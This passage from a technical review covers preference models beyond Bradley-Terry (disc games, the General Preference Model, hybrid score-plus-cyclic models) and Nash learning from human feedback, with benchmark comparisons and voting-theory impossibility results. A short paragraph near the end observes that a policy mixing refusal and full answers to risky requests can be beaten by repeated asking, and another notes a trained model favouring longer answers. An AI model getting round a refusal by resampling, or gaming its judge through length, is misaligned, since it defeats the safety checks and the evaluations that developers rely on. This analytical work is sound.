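| StarCraft | 39 | 0.571 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.675 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.624 | 0.621 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
| Go | 60 | 0.644 | 0.632 | 0.637 | – |
| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.689 | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| Chatbot Arena | 23,157 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.662 |

On the sparse datasets, a system with a single score per player always performed best. Tang and colleagues explain this by splitting a system's loss into the loss of the best fixed ratings chosen in hindsight and the regret, which is the extra loss from learning the ratings along the way. Giving players more numbers reduces the first part but increases the second. For Elo, the average regret is at most a constant times $\sqrt{N/T}$ for $N$ players and $T$ games, even if no Bradley-Terry model fits the data. In simulations of 100,000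 games that were transitive but didn't follow Bradley-Terry, Elo predicted better than the richer systems when there were 1,000 players, but they could overtake it when there were only 100.

The vectors did help with Hearthstone, where each player is a type of card deck and a deck can be built to counter another. They didn't help with Chatbot Arena, although it has far more games per player. So the votes between chatbots depart from the Bradley-Terry model, but apparently not in a way that vectors can capture. This is consistent with the cycles that Gharat and colleagues found, where the majorities were tiny, often 51% or 52%.

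The lesson about sparse data applies only loosely to reward models because, unlike a table of ratings, they can generalize from one answer to similar ones.

### Two numbers for each answer

The simplest model that can represent a cycle gives each answer $i$ two numbers, $u_i$ and $v_i$, and sets the log-odds that A beats B to

$$u_A v_B - u_B v_A .$$

In a game, $u$ could be a player's attack strength and $v$ the player's vulnerability. A does well if it attacks strongly and B is vulnerable. If every $v$ equals 1, the formula reduces to $u_A - u_B$, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Models that use vectors to represent matchups go back at least to a 2016 paper by Chen and Joachims, *Modeling Intransitivity in Matchup and Comparison Data*.

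Bertrand and colleagues call this a disc game and prove that, apart from borderline cases, it has only two forms. Each player is a point $(u, v)$, and the form depends on the convex hull of these points, which is the smallest convex shape containing them all. A single cycle runs through all the players if the origin is inside the hull, and there are no cycles if it is outside.

The second form matters for interpreting the experiments below, because it is more flexible than Bradley-Terry even though it is transitive. Bertrand and colleagues show that one can then rewrite the numbers so that every $v$ is positive, and the log-odds become

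$$v_A v_B\left(\frac{u_A}{v_A}-\frac{u_B}{v_B}\right).$$

The ratio $u/v$ is an ordinary score that determines the ranking. The extra number $v$ determines how decisive an answer's comparisons are. In the example where A narrowly beats everyone, scores of 2.94, 1.47 and 0 for A, B and C, with $v$ at 0.07, 2 and 1, reproduce all three win rates. A's wins are narrow because its $v$ is small. A model of this kind can therefore fit data better than Bradley-Terry without predicting any cycles.

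With more players, one disc game may not be enough. Bertrand and colleagues prove that any table of log-odds is a sum of disc games, at most one of which is transitive. They contrast this with m-Elo, which Balduzzi and colleagues proposed in 2018. m-Elo first gives each player an ordinary score based on their average log-odds against everyone else, as in the Hodge decomposition. The vectors then represent only the part of the log-odds that these scores don't capture.

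Bertrand and colleagues report that their method predicted the results of real games better than Elo did. But Tang and colleagues point out that such tests used tables of win rates for pairs of players, which are much more complete than ordinary records of who beat whom.

### The General Preference Model

Ratings belong to a fixed list of players, but a reward model has to judge answers it has never seen. In the General Preference Model, introduced in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, a language model reads a prompt and an answer and produces a vector instead of a single score. With two numbers per answer, the log-odds that A beats B are

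$$\lambda\,(a_1 b_2 - a_2 b_1),$$

where $(a_1,a_2)$ and $(b_1,b_2)$ are the vectors of the two answers and $\lambda$ is a scale that depends on the prompt. Mathematicians call such a product skew-symmetric, because swapping A and B changes its sign and nothing else. The model's prediction therefore can't depend on which answer comes first. Longer vectors add up several products of this kind, each with its own scale.

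In the standard version, every vector has length 1, so an answer with two numbers is a point on a circle. The product is then the sine of the angle from A to B. Three answers spaced 120 degrees apart form a cycle:

| Answer | Angle | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | (1, 0) |
| B | 120° | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| C | 240° | (−0.5, −0.87) |

The steps from A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A are each 120 degrees. The sine of 120 degrees is 0.87, so with a scale of 1, each answer beats the next with probability $\sigma(0.87)$, or 70%. This is almost exactly the cycle that forced the Bradley-Terry scores to be equal.

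If all the answers lie within half a circle, the angles rank them without a cycle, but the log-odds still don't have to add up. For example, angles of 0, 76 and 151 degrees with a scale of 0.42 reproduce the 60%, 60% and 55% from the first section's judges.

A language model that reads both answers together and predicts the winner can also represent cycles. But it has to run once for every pair, or 45 times for ten answers, and its prediction can change with the order of the answers. The General Preference Model runs once per answer, like an ordinary reward model. With long enough vectors, it can also represent any table of log-odds.

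To test the General Preference Model on cycles, the researchers used UltraFeedback's separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. They looked for trios of answers in which A was rated above B on one quality, B above C on another, and C above A on another. The winner of each pair was the answer rated higher on that pair's quality. This gave four datasets of 216 to 363 examples each. The General Preference Model predicted the winner correctly 100% of the time on all four, while a Bradley-Terry model was correct between 50.0% and 62.9% of the time.

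No set of scores can get more than two of the three pairs in a cycle right, so a Bradley-Terry model could have scored at most 66.7%. The researchers also trained the models for 50 passes through the data and tested them on different pairs from the same datasets. The result confirms that a language model can learn vectors that form cycles, but it doesn't show that the model can predict which new answers will form one. The cyclic judgments also didn't come from people.

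The researchers then trained both models on about 80,000 ordinary comparisons and tested them on RewardBench. With Gemma-2B as the starting model, the General Preference Model scored 82.3% and the Bradley-Terry model 74.9%. With the larger Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 91.9% and 90.6%.

Training a policy with the General Preference Model had mixed results. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B in three rounds, raising the probability of answers that scored well on average against other answers to the same prompt. After the third round, with preference models based on Gemma-2B, the policy trained with the General Preference Model won 48.3% of comparisons with GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval, compared with 44.2% for the policy trained with Bradley-Terry. But its answers were also 20% longer, and on the version of the benchmark that corrects for length, it scored 37.7%, compared with 42.2% for the Bradley-Terry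 policy.

The researchers suggest that the vectors may better capture the value of thorough answers that meet several needs at once. A simpler explanation is that the model had learned to favour longer answers, as the AI judge also did. The two explanations are hard to separate without human judgments of the answers.

### A score plus a cyclic part

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that the General Preference Model has trouble with a common situation, in which one answer is clearly best and the others form a cycle. With two numbers per answer, the model can't represent this, because an answer beats only those in the half circle ahead of it, and the answers in a cycle can't all fit in one half circle.

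Four numbers per answer are enough, since one pair can represent the cycle and the other the best answer's lead. Huang and colleagues also argue that for vectors of any fixed length, some cycles make it impossible to represent a best answer as well. Their proof is less convincing, because it fixes the vectors of the answers in the cycle in advance. Their own four-number construction handles a cycle with the same win rates by giving those answers different vectors.

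They propose a model that keeps an ordinary score and adds a vector:

$$\text{log-odds that A beats B} = r_A - r_B + \lambda\,(a_1 b_2 - a_2 b_1).$$

They call it the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model. In the 70% cycle, with all three scores at 0 and $\lambda$ close to 1, we can add a fourth answer, D, with a score of 3. The vector part can reduce D's lead by at most about 1, so D beats each of the others at least 88% of the time. The three original answers still form a cycle.

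Huang and colleagues tested this on UltraFeedback trios with constructed cycles, adding to each a fourth answer that beat the other three on the chosen qualities. Three of the six pairs in each set of four include the best answer. The models learned these three pairs first, which brought accuracy to about 75%, and then learned the cycle. The hybrid model learned to identify the best answer faster than a General Preference Model with four numbers and finished with higher accuracy. But a General Preference Model with two numbers never learned the cycle, as the theory predicts.

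The explicit score makes the model easier to interpret only if the vector part is purely cyclic. This requires the vectors to average to zero, so that no answer gains an advantage over the rest from its vector alone. Huang and colleagues found an average of about (0.13, −0.51) in a trained model, and they acknowledge that the vectors may therefore encode part of the ranking.

### Cycles or extra capacity?

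Both alternatives beat Bradley-Terry on ordinary benchmarks. The table gives the score of the best version of each model, as a percentage. Huang and colleagues trained all three models themselves for the last two rows of each block.

| Starting model and test | Bradley-Terry | General Preference Model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, RewardBench, original paper | 74.85 | 82.29 | – |
| Gemma-2B, RewardBench, retrained | 79.76 | 80.99 | 82.20 |
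| Gemma-2B, RewardBench 2 | 55.93 | 56.40 | 57.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench, original paper | 90.56 | 91.90 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench, retrained | 90.46 | 91.14 | 91.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench 2 | 70.10 | 70.08 | 70.95 |

The biggest gain in the table, the General Preference Model's 7.4 points over Bradley-Terry with Gemma-2B, fell to 1.2 points when Huang and colleagues retrained both models. The gap shrank mostly because Bradley-Terry scored higher, so the baseline in the original comparison seems to have been weak. With Llama, the General Preference Model did no better than Bradley-Terry on RewardBench 2, a harder test in which a model usually has to pick the one good answer out of four.

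The hybrid model's gains are more consistent but small. Huang and colleagues emphasize its results on the part of RewardBench 2 that includes several equally valid answers, where it scored 74.51% with Llama and the other two models each scored 73.53%. Those percentages fit a set of 102 prompts, so the difference is one prompt. The hybrid model scored 3.8 points higher than Bradley-Terry on factual accuracy but 4.4 points lower on mathematics.

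Representing a cycle among answers can't directly improve a model's results on these tests. RewardBench has two answers per prompt, and RewardBench 2 tests only whether the good answers rank above the bad ones. A single score per answer can represent either perfectly. Learning cycles could help indirectly if they existed between styles of answer, since the model would then predict individual pairs better. But a correct answer should beat an incorrect one whatever its style, so learning these cycles seems unlikely to improve factual accuracy.

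Extra capacity is a more likely explanation. Even without any cycles, vectors let a model make some comparisons more decisive than others, and the scale $\lambda$ lets it adjust its confidence to the prompt. Vectors may also make training easier. Design choices that have little to do with cycles changed the results by about as much as the switch from Bradley-Terry did. In the original paper, 16 Llama-based versions of the General Preference Model scored between 90.18% and 91.90%, and three of them did worse than Bradley-Terry. Huang and colleagues forced the vectors in their hybrid model to have length 1, which was meant to help keep that part of the model cyclic. When they removed this constraint, one version reached 71.25% on RewardBench 2, the best score of any Llama version they tested.

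Their policy training offers another clue. They used the preference models in SPPO, a method in which a language model learns to win against its own answers over several rounds. They also tried a schedule that changes the weight of the two parts of the hybrid model. In round $t$, the log-odds are

$$\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt t}\right)\times\text{score part}+\left(1-\frac{1}{\sqrt t}\right)\times\text{cyclic part}.$$

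In the first round, the score part counts double and the cyclic part doesn't count at all. By the third and last round, its weight has risen to only 0.42. With preference models based on Llama, this schedule reached 41.9% on the length-corrected version of AlpacaEval. The hybrid model with constant weights reached 40.6%, the same as Bradley-Terry. The reverse schedule, which begins with the cyclic part alone, reached 38.7%.

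Huang and colleagues interpret this as a benefit of learning general quality before finer distinctions. We would also expect it if the cyclic part were mostly noise. But the schedule also increases the weight of the score part, which could help for unrelated reasons. With preference models based on Gemma-2B, the hybrid model did beat Bradley-Terry with constant weights, by 43.0% to 40.1%.

A better control would be a model that has the same number of outputs but can't represent cycles. The transitive disc game is one, since it gives each answer a score and a positive number for how decisive its comparisons are. If it matched the General Preference Model on ordinary benchmarks, cycles could not be the reason for the gains. Neither paper includes such a model in its benchmark comparisons. Researchers could also take trios of real answers that a trained vector model predicts will form a cycle,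 and ask enough people to compare each pair. If the majorities didn't form a cycle, the vectors would have been fitting something else.

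## What should a policy aim for when no answer beats all others?

With a reward model, the goal of training is to write answers that score highly. A pairwise preference model predicts how often judges prefer one answer to another, which doesn't by itself set a goal. In the cycle from the previous section, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. C is therefore the best answer to write if the rival answer is A, and the worst if it is B.

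The choice would be easier if there were a Condorcet winner, an answer that beats each of the others more than half the time. A three-way cycle has none, because every answer loses to another. A developer could train the policy to beat a fixed opponent, such as the reference model, but the result would depend on what that opponent writes. If the opponent mostly wrote A, the policy would learn to write C, which beats A but loses to B.

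### A mixture that no rival beats

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed letting the opponent adapt. Two copies of the policy compete, and each tries to write answers that judges prefer to the other's. The goal is the policy with the best win rate against its most dangerous rival:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi \text{ beats } \pi') .$$

The game is symmetric, so $\pi^*$ wins at least half the time against every other policy. If both players use it, neither can gain by changing its policy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Gölz and colleagues point out that voting theorists already knew this solution as maximal lotteries, a rule that picks the winner by a weighted random draw.

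For the 70% cycle, suppose the policy writes the three answers with probabilities $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$. A rival that always writes A wins with probability $0.5p_A+0.7p_B+0.3p_C$, which is at most one half only if $p_B$ doesn't exceed $p_C$. Likewise, a rival that always writes B requires that $p_C$ not exceed $p_A$, and one that always writes C requires that $p_A$ not exceed $p_B$. All three probabilities must therefore be equal, so the policy writes each answer a third of the time.

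In an uneven cycle, let $a$ be the amount by which A's win rate against B exceeds one half, $b$ the same for B against C, and $c$ for C against A. The solution is

$$p_A : p_B : p_C = b : c : a ,$$

so each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. If A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% and C beats A 70%, the policy writes A 14% of the time, B 29% and C 57%. This may look odd, because A has the best average record and a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons would rank it first. But C's one defeat is the narrowest, so the policy can rely on C most. The danger is then a rival who writes B, and A beats B so heavily that a small share of A is enough to deter it.

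Munos and colleagues also show that the mixture changes smoothly with the population. In their example, three groups each have one firm preference, and these preferences form a cycle. If the groups make up 32%, 34% and 34% of the population, the Nash policy gives the three answers 34%, 34% and 32% of the time. A policy that maximises a Bradley-Terry reward gives only the first answer. If the first group grows to 34% and the others shrink to 33% each, the Bradley-Terry policy gives only the second.

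In practice, both copies also pay a penalty for moving away from the reference model, with a constant $\tau$ in the role of $\beta$. The game then has exactly one solution, which satisfies

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{P(y \text{ beats } \pi^*)/\tau} .$$

This policy has the same form as the best policy in ordinary RLHF, except that the answer's win rate against the policy itself replaces the reward. The penalty weakens the guarantee, because a policy that differs more from the reference model may now beat this one more than half the time.

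### Training by self-play

Repeatedly training a policy to beat its last version fails when preferences form a cycle. A policy that writes A is replaced by one that writes C, then by one that writes B, then by one that writes A again. With smaller training steps, the policy can still circle the solution without reaching it. The average of all the past policies approaches the solution, but storing and running many language models takes a lot of memory and compute.

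Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, avoids this by having the policy play against a blend of itself and the reference model. The policy and the blend each answer the same prompt, and the reward is the preference model's estimate of the policy's chance of winning. Munos and colleagues prove that if the policy can assign any probabilities to the possible answers, its latest version converges to the penalised solution, so there is no need to keep earlier versions.

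They tested it on summaries of Reddit posts, with Google's PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The best of six blends beat a model trained by RLHF 59.8% of the time, and the other five won between 28.4% and 56.1%. Self-play without a blend won 48.9%, and training against the fixed initial model won 14.8%. The researchers say they did not intend to show that any method was superior, and they had not tuned the methods individually.

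Many variants followed. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Preference Human Feedback*, Munos, Piot and colleagues (2024) extended Nash-MD to conversations and matched reward-based training in a setting where a true reward existed. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* trains a policy by self-play, with updates designed to keep its long-run regret low. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies self-play to image generators, with an extra penalty that keeps each new policy close to the last. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) say that standard iterative training can explore too few alternatives, and that the resulting loss can grow exponentially as the penalty on leaving the reference model weakens. Their version makes the policy explore deliberately.

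Self-play has produced large benchmark gains, but these are poor evidence about cycles. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Direct Nash Optimization, a 2024 method. Over three rounds, their version raised Llama 3.1 8B's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval from 31.7% to 45.3%, and Mistral 7B's from 6.8% to 18.4%. Each result comes from a single run, and GPT-4o also scored the training answers and judged the results.

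The practical version of the method resembles repeated DPO. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, GPT-4o scores them along with its own answer, and DPO trains on pairs whose scores are far apart. Pairs chosen by score can't contain a cycle, so the gains must come from something other than handling cycles. In a separate set of runs, leaving out GPT-4o's own answers, leaving out pairs from earlier rounds, or keeping only pairs that GPT-4o's answer won lowered performance by 6 to 10 points. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that the theory's guarantees don't apply to the practical version.

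Other results support the same conclusion. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* reached 42.6% on AlpacaEval, while SimPO, which doesn't use a game, reached 44.7% starting from a different version of the same Llama model. Huang and colleagues reached 44.75% with self-play on their hybrid of scores and vectors, but with some settings a plain Bradley-Terry model did as well.

### When no reward function will do

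Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, argue that cycles are almost unavoidable. They require only that a reward function give the higher score to whichever of two answers a majority prefers, however small the gap. If there are no exact ties, such a function exists if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. Without a cycle, one can sort the answers and use their ranks as scores.

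To tell whether any cycle exists, it is enough to look for cycles of three answers. If A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle if C beats A, and A, C and D form one if A beats C. By the same argument, any longer cycle also contains three answers that form a cycle.

Liu and colleagues then suppose that each of $m$ annotators has a strict ranking of $n$ answers, and that the majority decides each pair. If every ranking is equally likely and there are at least three annotators, the chance of at least one cycle is at least

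$$1-c_1e^{-c_2 n}$$

for some positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$. The reason is easy to see with three annotators. Their rankings of three answers can combine in 216 ways, of which 12 produce a majority cycle, or one in 18. Thirty answers contain ten separate triples, so the chance that at least one of these is cyclic is 44%. With 300 answers it is 99.7%. Counting overlapping triples would only raise these figures. Still, any particular triple has the same one-in-18 chance as before. The theorem is about whether a cycle exists somewhere among many answers.

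The result also holds under the Luce model, which lets some answers be better than others. Each answer has a positive weight $\lambda$. An annotator picks a favourite with probability proportional to its weight, then picks the next from those left in the same way, and so on. The bound has the same form as long as the weights stay within fixed limits, though the constants now depend on those limits and on the number of annotators.

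A cycle doesn't always make the Nash policy a mixture. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three answers form a cycle but a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote, so the policy writes only the fourth. They prove that, without ties or a penalty, the Nash policy writes a single answer exactly when there is a Condorcet winner. Under the Luce model, the chance of one shrinks roughly in proportion to

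$$n^{\,1-m/\lceil m/2\rceil},$$

where $\lceil m/2\rceil$ is half the number of annotators, rounded up. With three annotators this is $1/\sqrt n$, so a hundred times as many answers makes a winner about ten times less likely.

Liu and colleagues say a mixed policy helps minorities because it represents more than one view. But the Nash policy can still leave out some answers entirely. With two answers and a 51% majority, it always writes the majority's choice. In another of their examples, four answers form a cycle, but the policy writes only three of them. Ordinary RLHF can preserve the minority's choice in the two-answer case. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference model that writes both answers equally often, its best policy writes the majority's choice 51% of the time and the minority's 49%.

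### Do annotators rank answers at random?

The Luce model has a property that changes how one should read the impossibility result. The chance that an annotator ranks answer $i$ above answer $j$ is

$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\lambda_j},$$

which is the Bradley-Terry model with rewards $\log\lambda$. A reward model could therefore represent the whole population perfectly. The cycles come from asking only a few people. Suppose the population prefers A to B 60% of the time, B to C 60% and A to C 69%. Three annotators drawn from it produce a majority cycle 4% of the time, and a thousand annotators practically never do. These are cycles in votes, not intransitive preferences. They would matter if the few annotators were the only people whose views counted, such as a panel of specialists.

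If all rankings were equally likely, about 9% of triples would form cycles, even in large groups. The sushi votes that Duan and colleagues analysed offer a rough test of this assumption. Ten kinds of sushi form 120 triples, so we would expect ten or eleven cycles. There were none, which suggests that people's tastes in sushi have a good deal in common.

The other assumptions also match practice only loosely. Chatbot Arena voters decline to pick a winner about a third of the time, so strict rankings are an idealization. Fixed limits on the weights are implausible if the answers include both correct solutions and gibberish, but more plausible if they are thousands of rewordings of one good answer. Cycles among these rewordings would hardly matter, because readers would be content with any of them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that annotators usually rank only a few answers and that training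 stops before a policy collapses completely.

### Improving an answer step by step

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, object that planning for the worst possible rival may be too pessimistic. They propose starting from an answer $x$ by the reference model and replacing it with a new answer $y$, drawn with probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{U(x,y)},$$

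where $U(x,y)$ measures how strongly people prefer $y$ to $x$. Repeating the step produces a Markov chain, a random process in which each answer depends only on the one before. The goal is the distribution of answers that the chain settles into.

If $U$ is a difference of rewards, $r(y)-r(x)$, the next answer doesn't depend on the current one, and a single step gives the ordinary RLHF policy. Otherwise the chain takes longer to settle, and Koriyama and Liang prove that how long it takes depends on how far $U$ is from such a difference. The next table applies this to the uneven cycle above, with the log-odds as $U$ and a reference model that produces all three answers equally often. The reward in the first row is an answer's average log-odds against the reference model's answers.

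| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with average log-odds as the reward | 48% | 17% | 35% |
| Nash policy with the same penalty | 37% | 19% | 44% |
| Markov chain | 36% | 24% | 40% |
| Nash policy without a penalty | 14% | 29% | 57% |

With a penalty of this size, the Nash policy and the chain are fairly close even though the cycle is strong. Koriyama and Liang prove that the two are nearly the same when the cyclic part is small, and that two steps of either account for most of their difference from RLHF.

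The chain could also help a user who keeps asking for a better answer. When three annotators' different rankings form a cycle, an annotator drawing from the even mixture needs three draws on average to get their favourite answer. Always moving to the answer that most people prefer to the current one takes two on average. Drawing from the mixture without repeats would also take two, so this example is weak evidence that the chain helps. The paper is theoretical and includes no test on a language model.

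### Is a mixture worth having?

A mixture may give the same user contradictory answers on different days. This is harmless when the choice is between poems, but if the cycle is among refusing a risky request, answering it in part and answering it in full, anyone who wants the full answer can keep asking until they get it. A developer could fix the random draw for each user, but different users would still get different answers. The guarantee also applies only before the draw. In the 70% cycle, whichever answer the policy writes, 70% of judges would have preferred one of the others.

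Nash policies also ignore how strongly people feel. Liu and colleagues give an example with five annotators, two of whom rank the answers A, B, C and three of whom rank them C, A, B. C is the Condorcet winner because it beats each rival by three votes to two, so the Nash policy outputs only C. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons ranks A first. A may be the better compromise, since nobody ranks it last and two people rank C last.

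The best reply comes from Gölz and colleagues, who showed that any method using one comparison per user can fall well short of the best average value, and that Nash learning has the smallest possible worst-case shortfall. When users choose very consistently, the best achievable average is, in the worst case, about $k/2$ times what Nash learning achieves and at least about $k$ times what RLHF achieves, where $k$ measures that consistency. If the policy must also stay near the reference model, Nash learning keeps its guarantee, but RLHF's worst-case shortfall can grow exponentially with $k$. RLHF could still do better than Nash learning on an ordinary population, as it may for the five annotators.

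Nash learning can be useful even if most observed cycles are noise, because it can help when there is no cycle. In Bertrand and colleagues' three-player game, the Bradley-Terry model ranks B above the Condorcet winner A, but the Nash policy without a penalty outputs A. Munos and colleagues also expect a pairwise model to depend less than a reward model on which answers the developer chose to compare. With enough votes, false cycles arise mainly among nearly tied answers, so mixing those answers does little harm.

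*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a mathematical review, notes, however, that finding the equilibrium is a harder optimization problem than RLHF. A developer could check whether it is worth solving by sampling eight answers to each of a few hundred prompts, estimating the win rates for all 28 pairs of answers to each prompt, and computing each prompt's Nash mixture directly. If the mixture nearly always puts all its weight on the answer with the highest reward, solving the game would change little.
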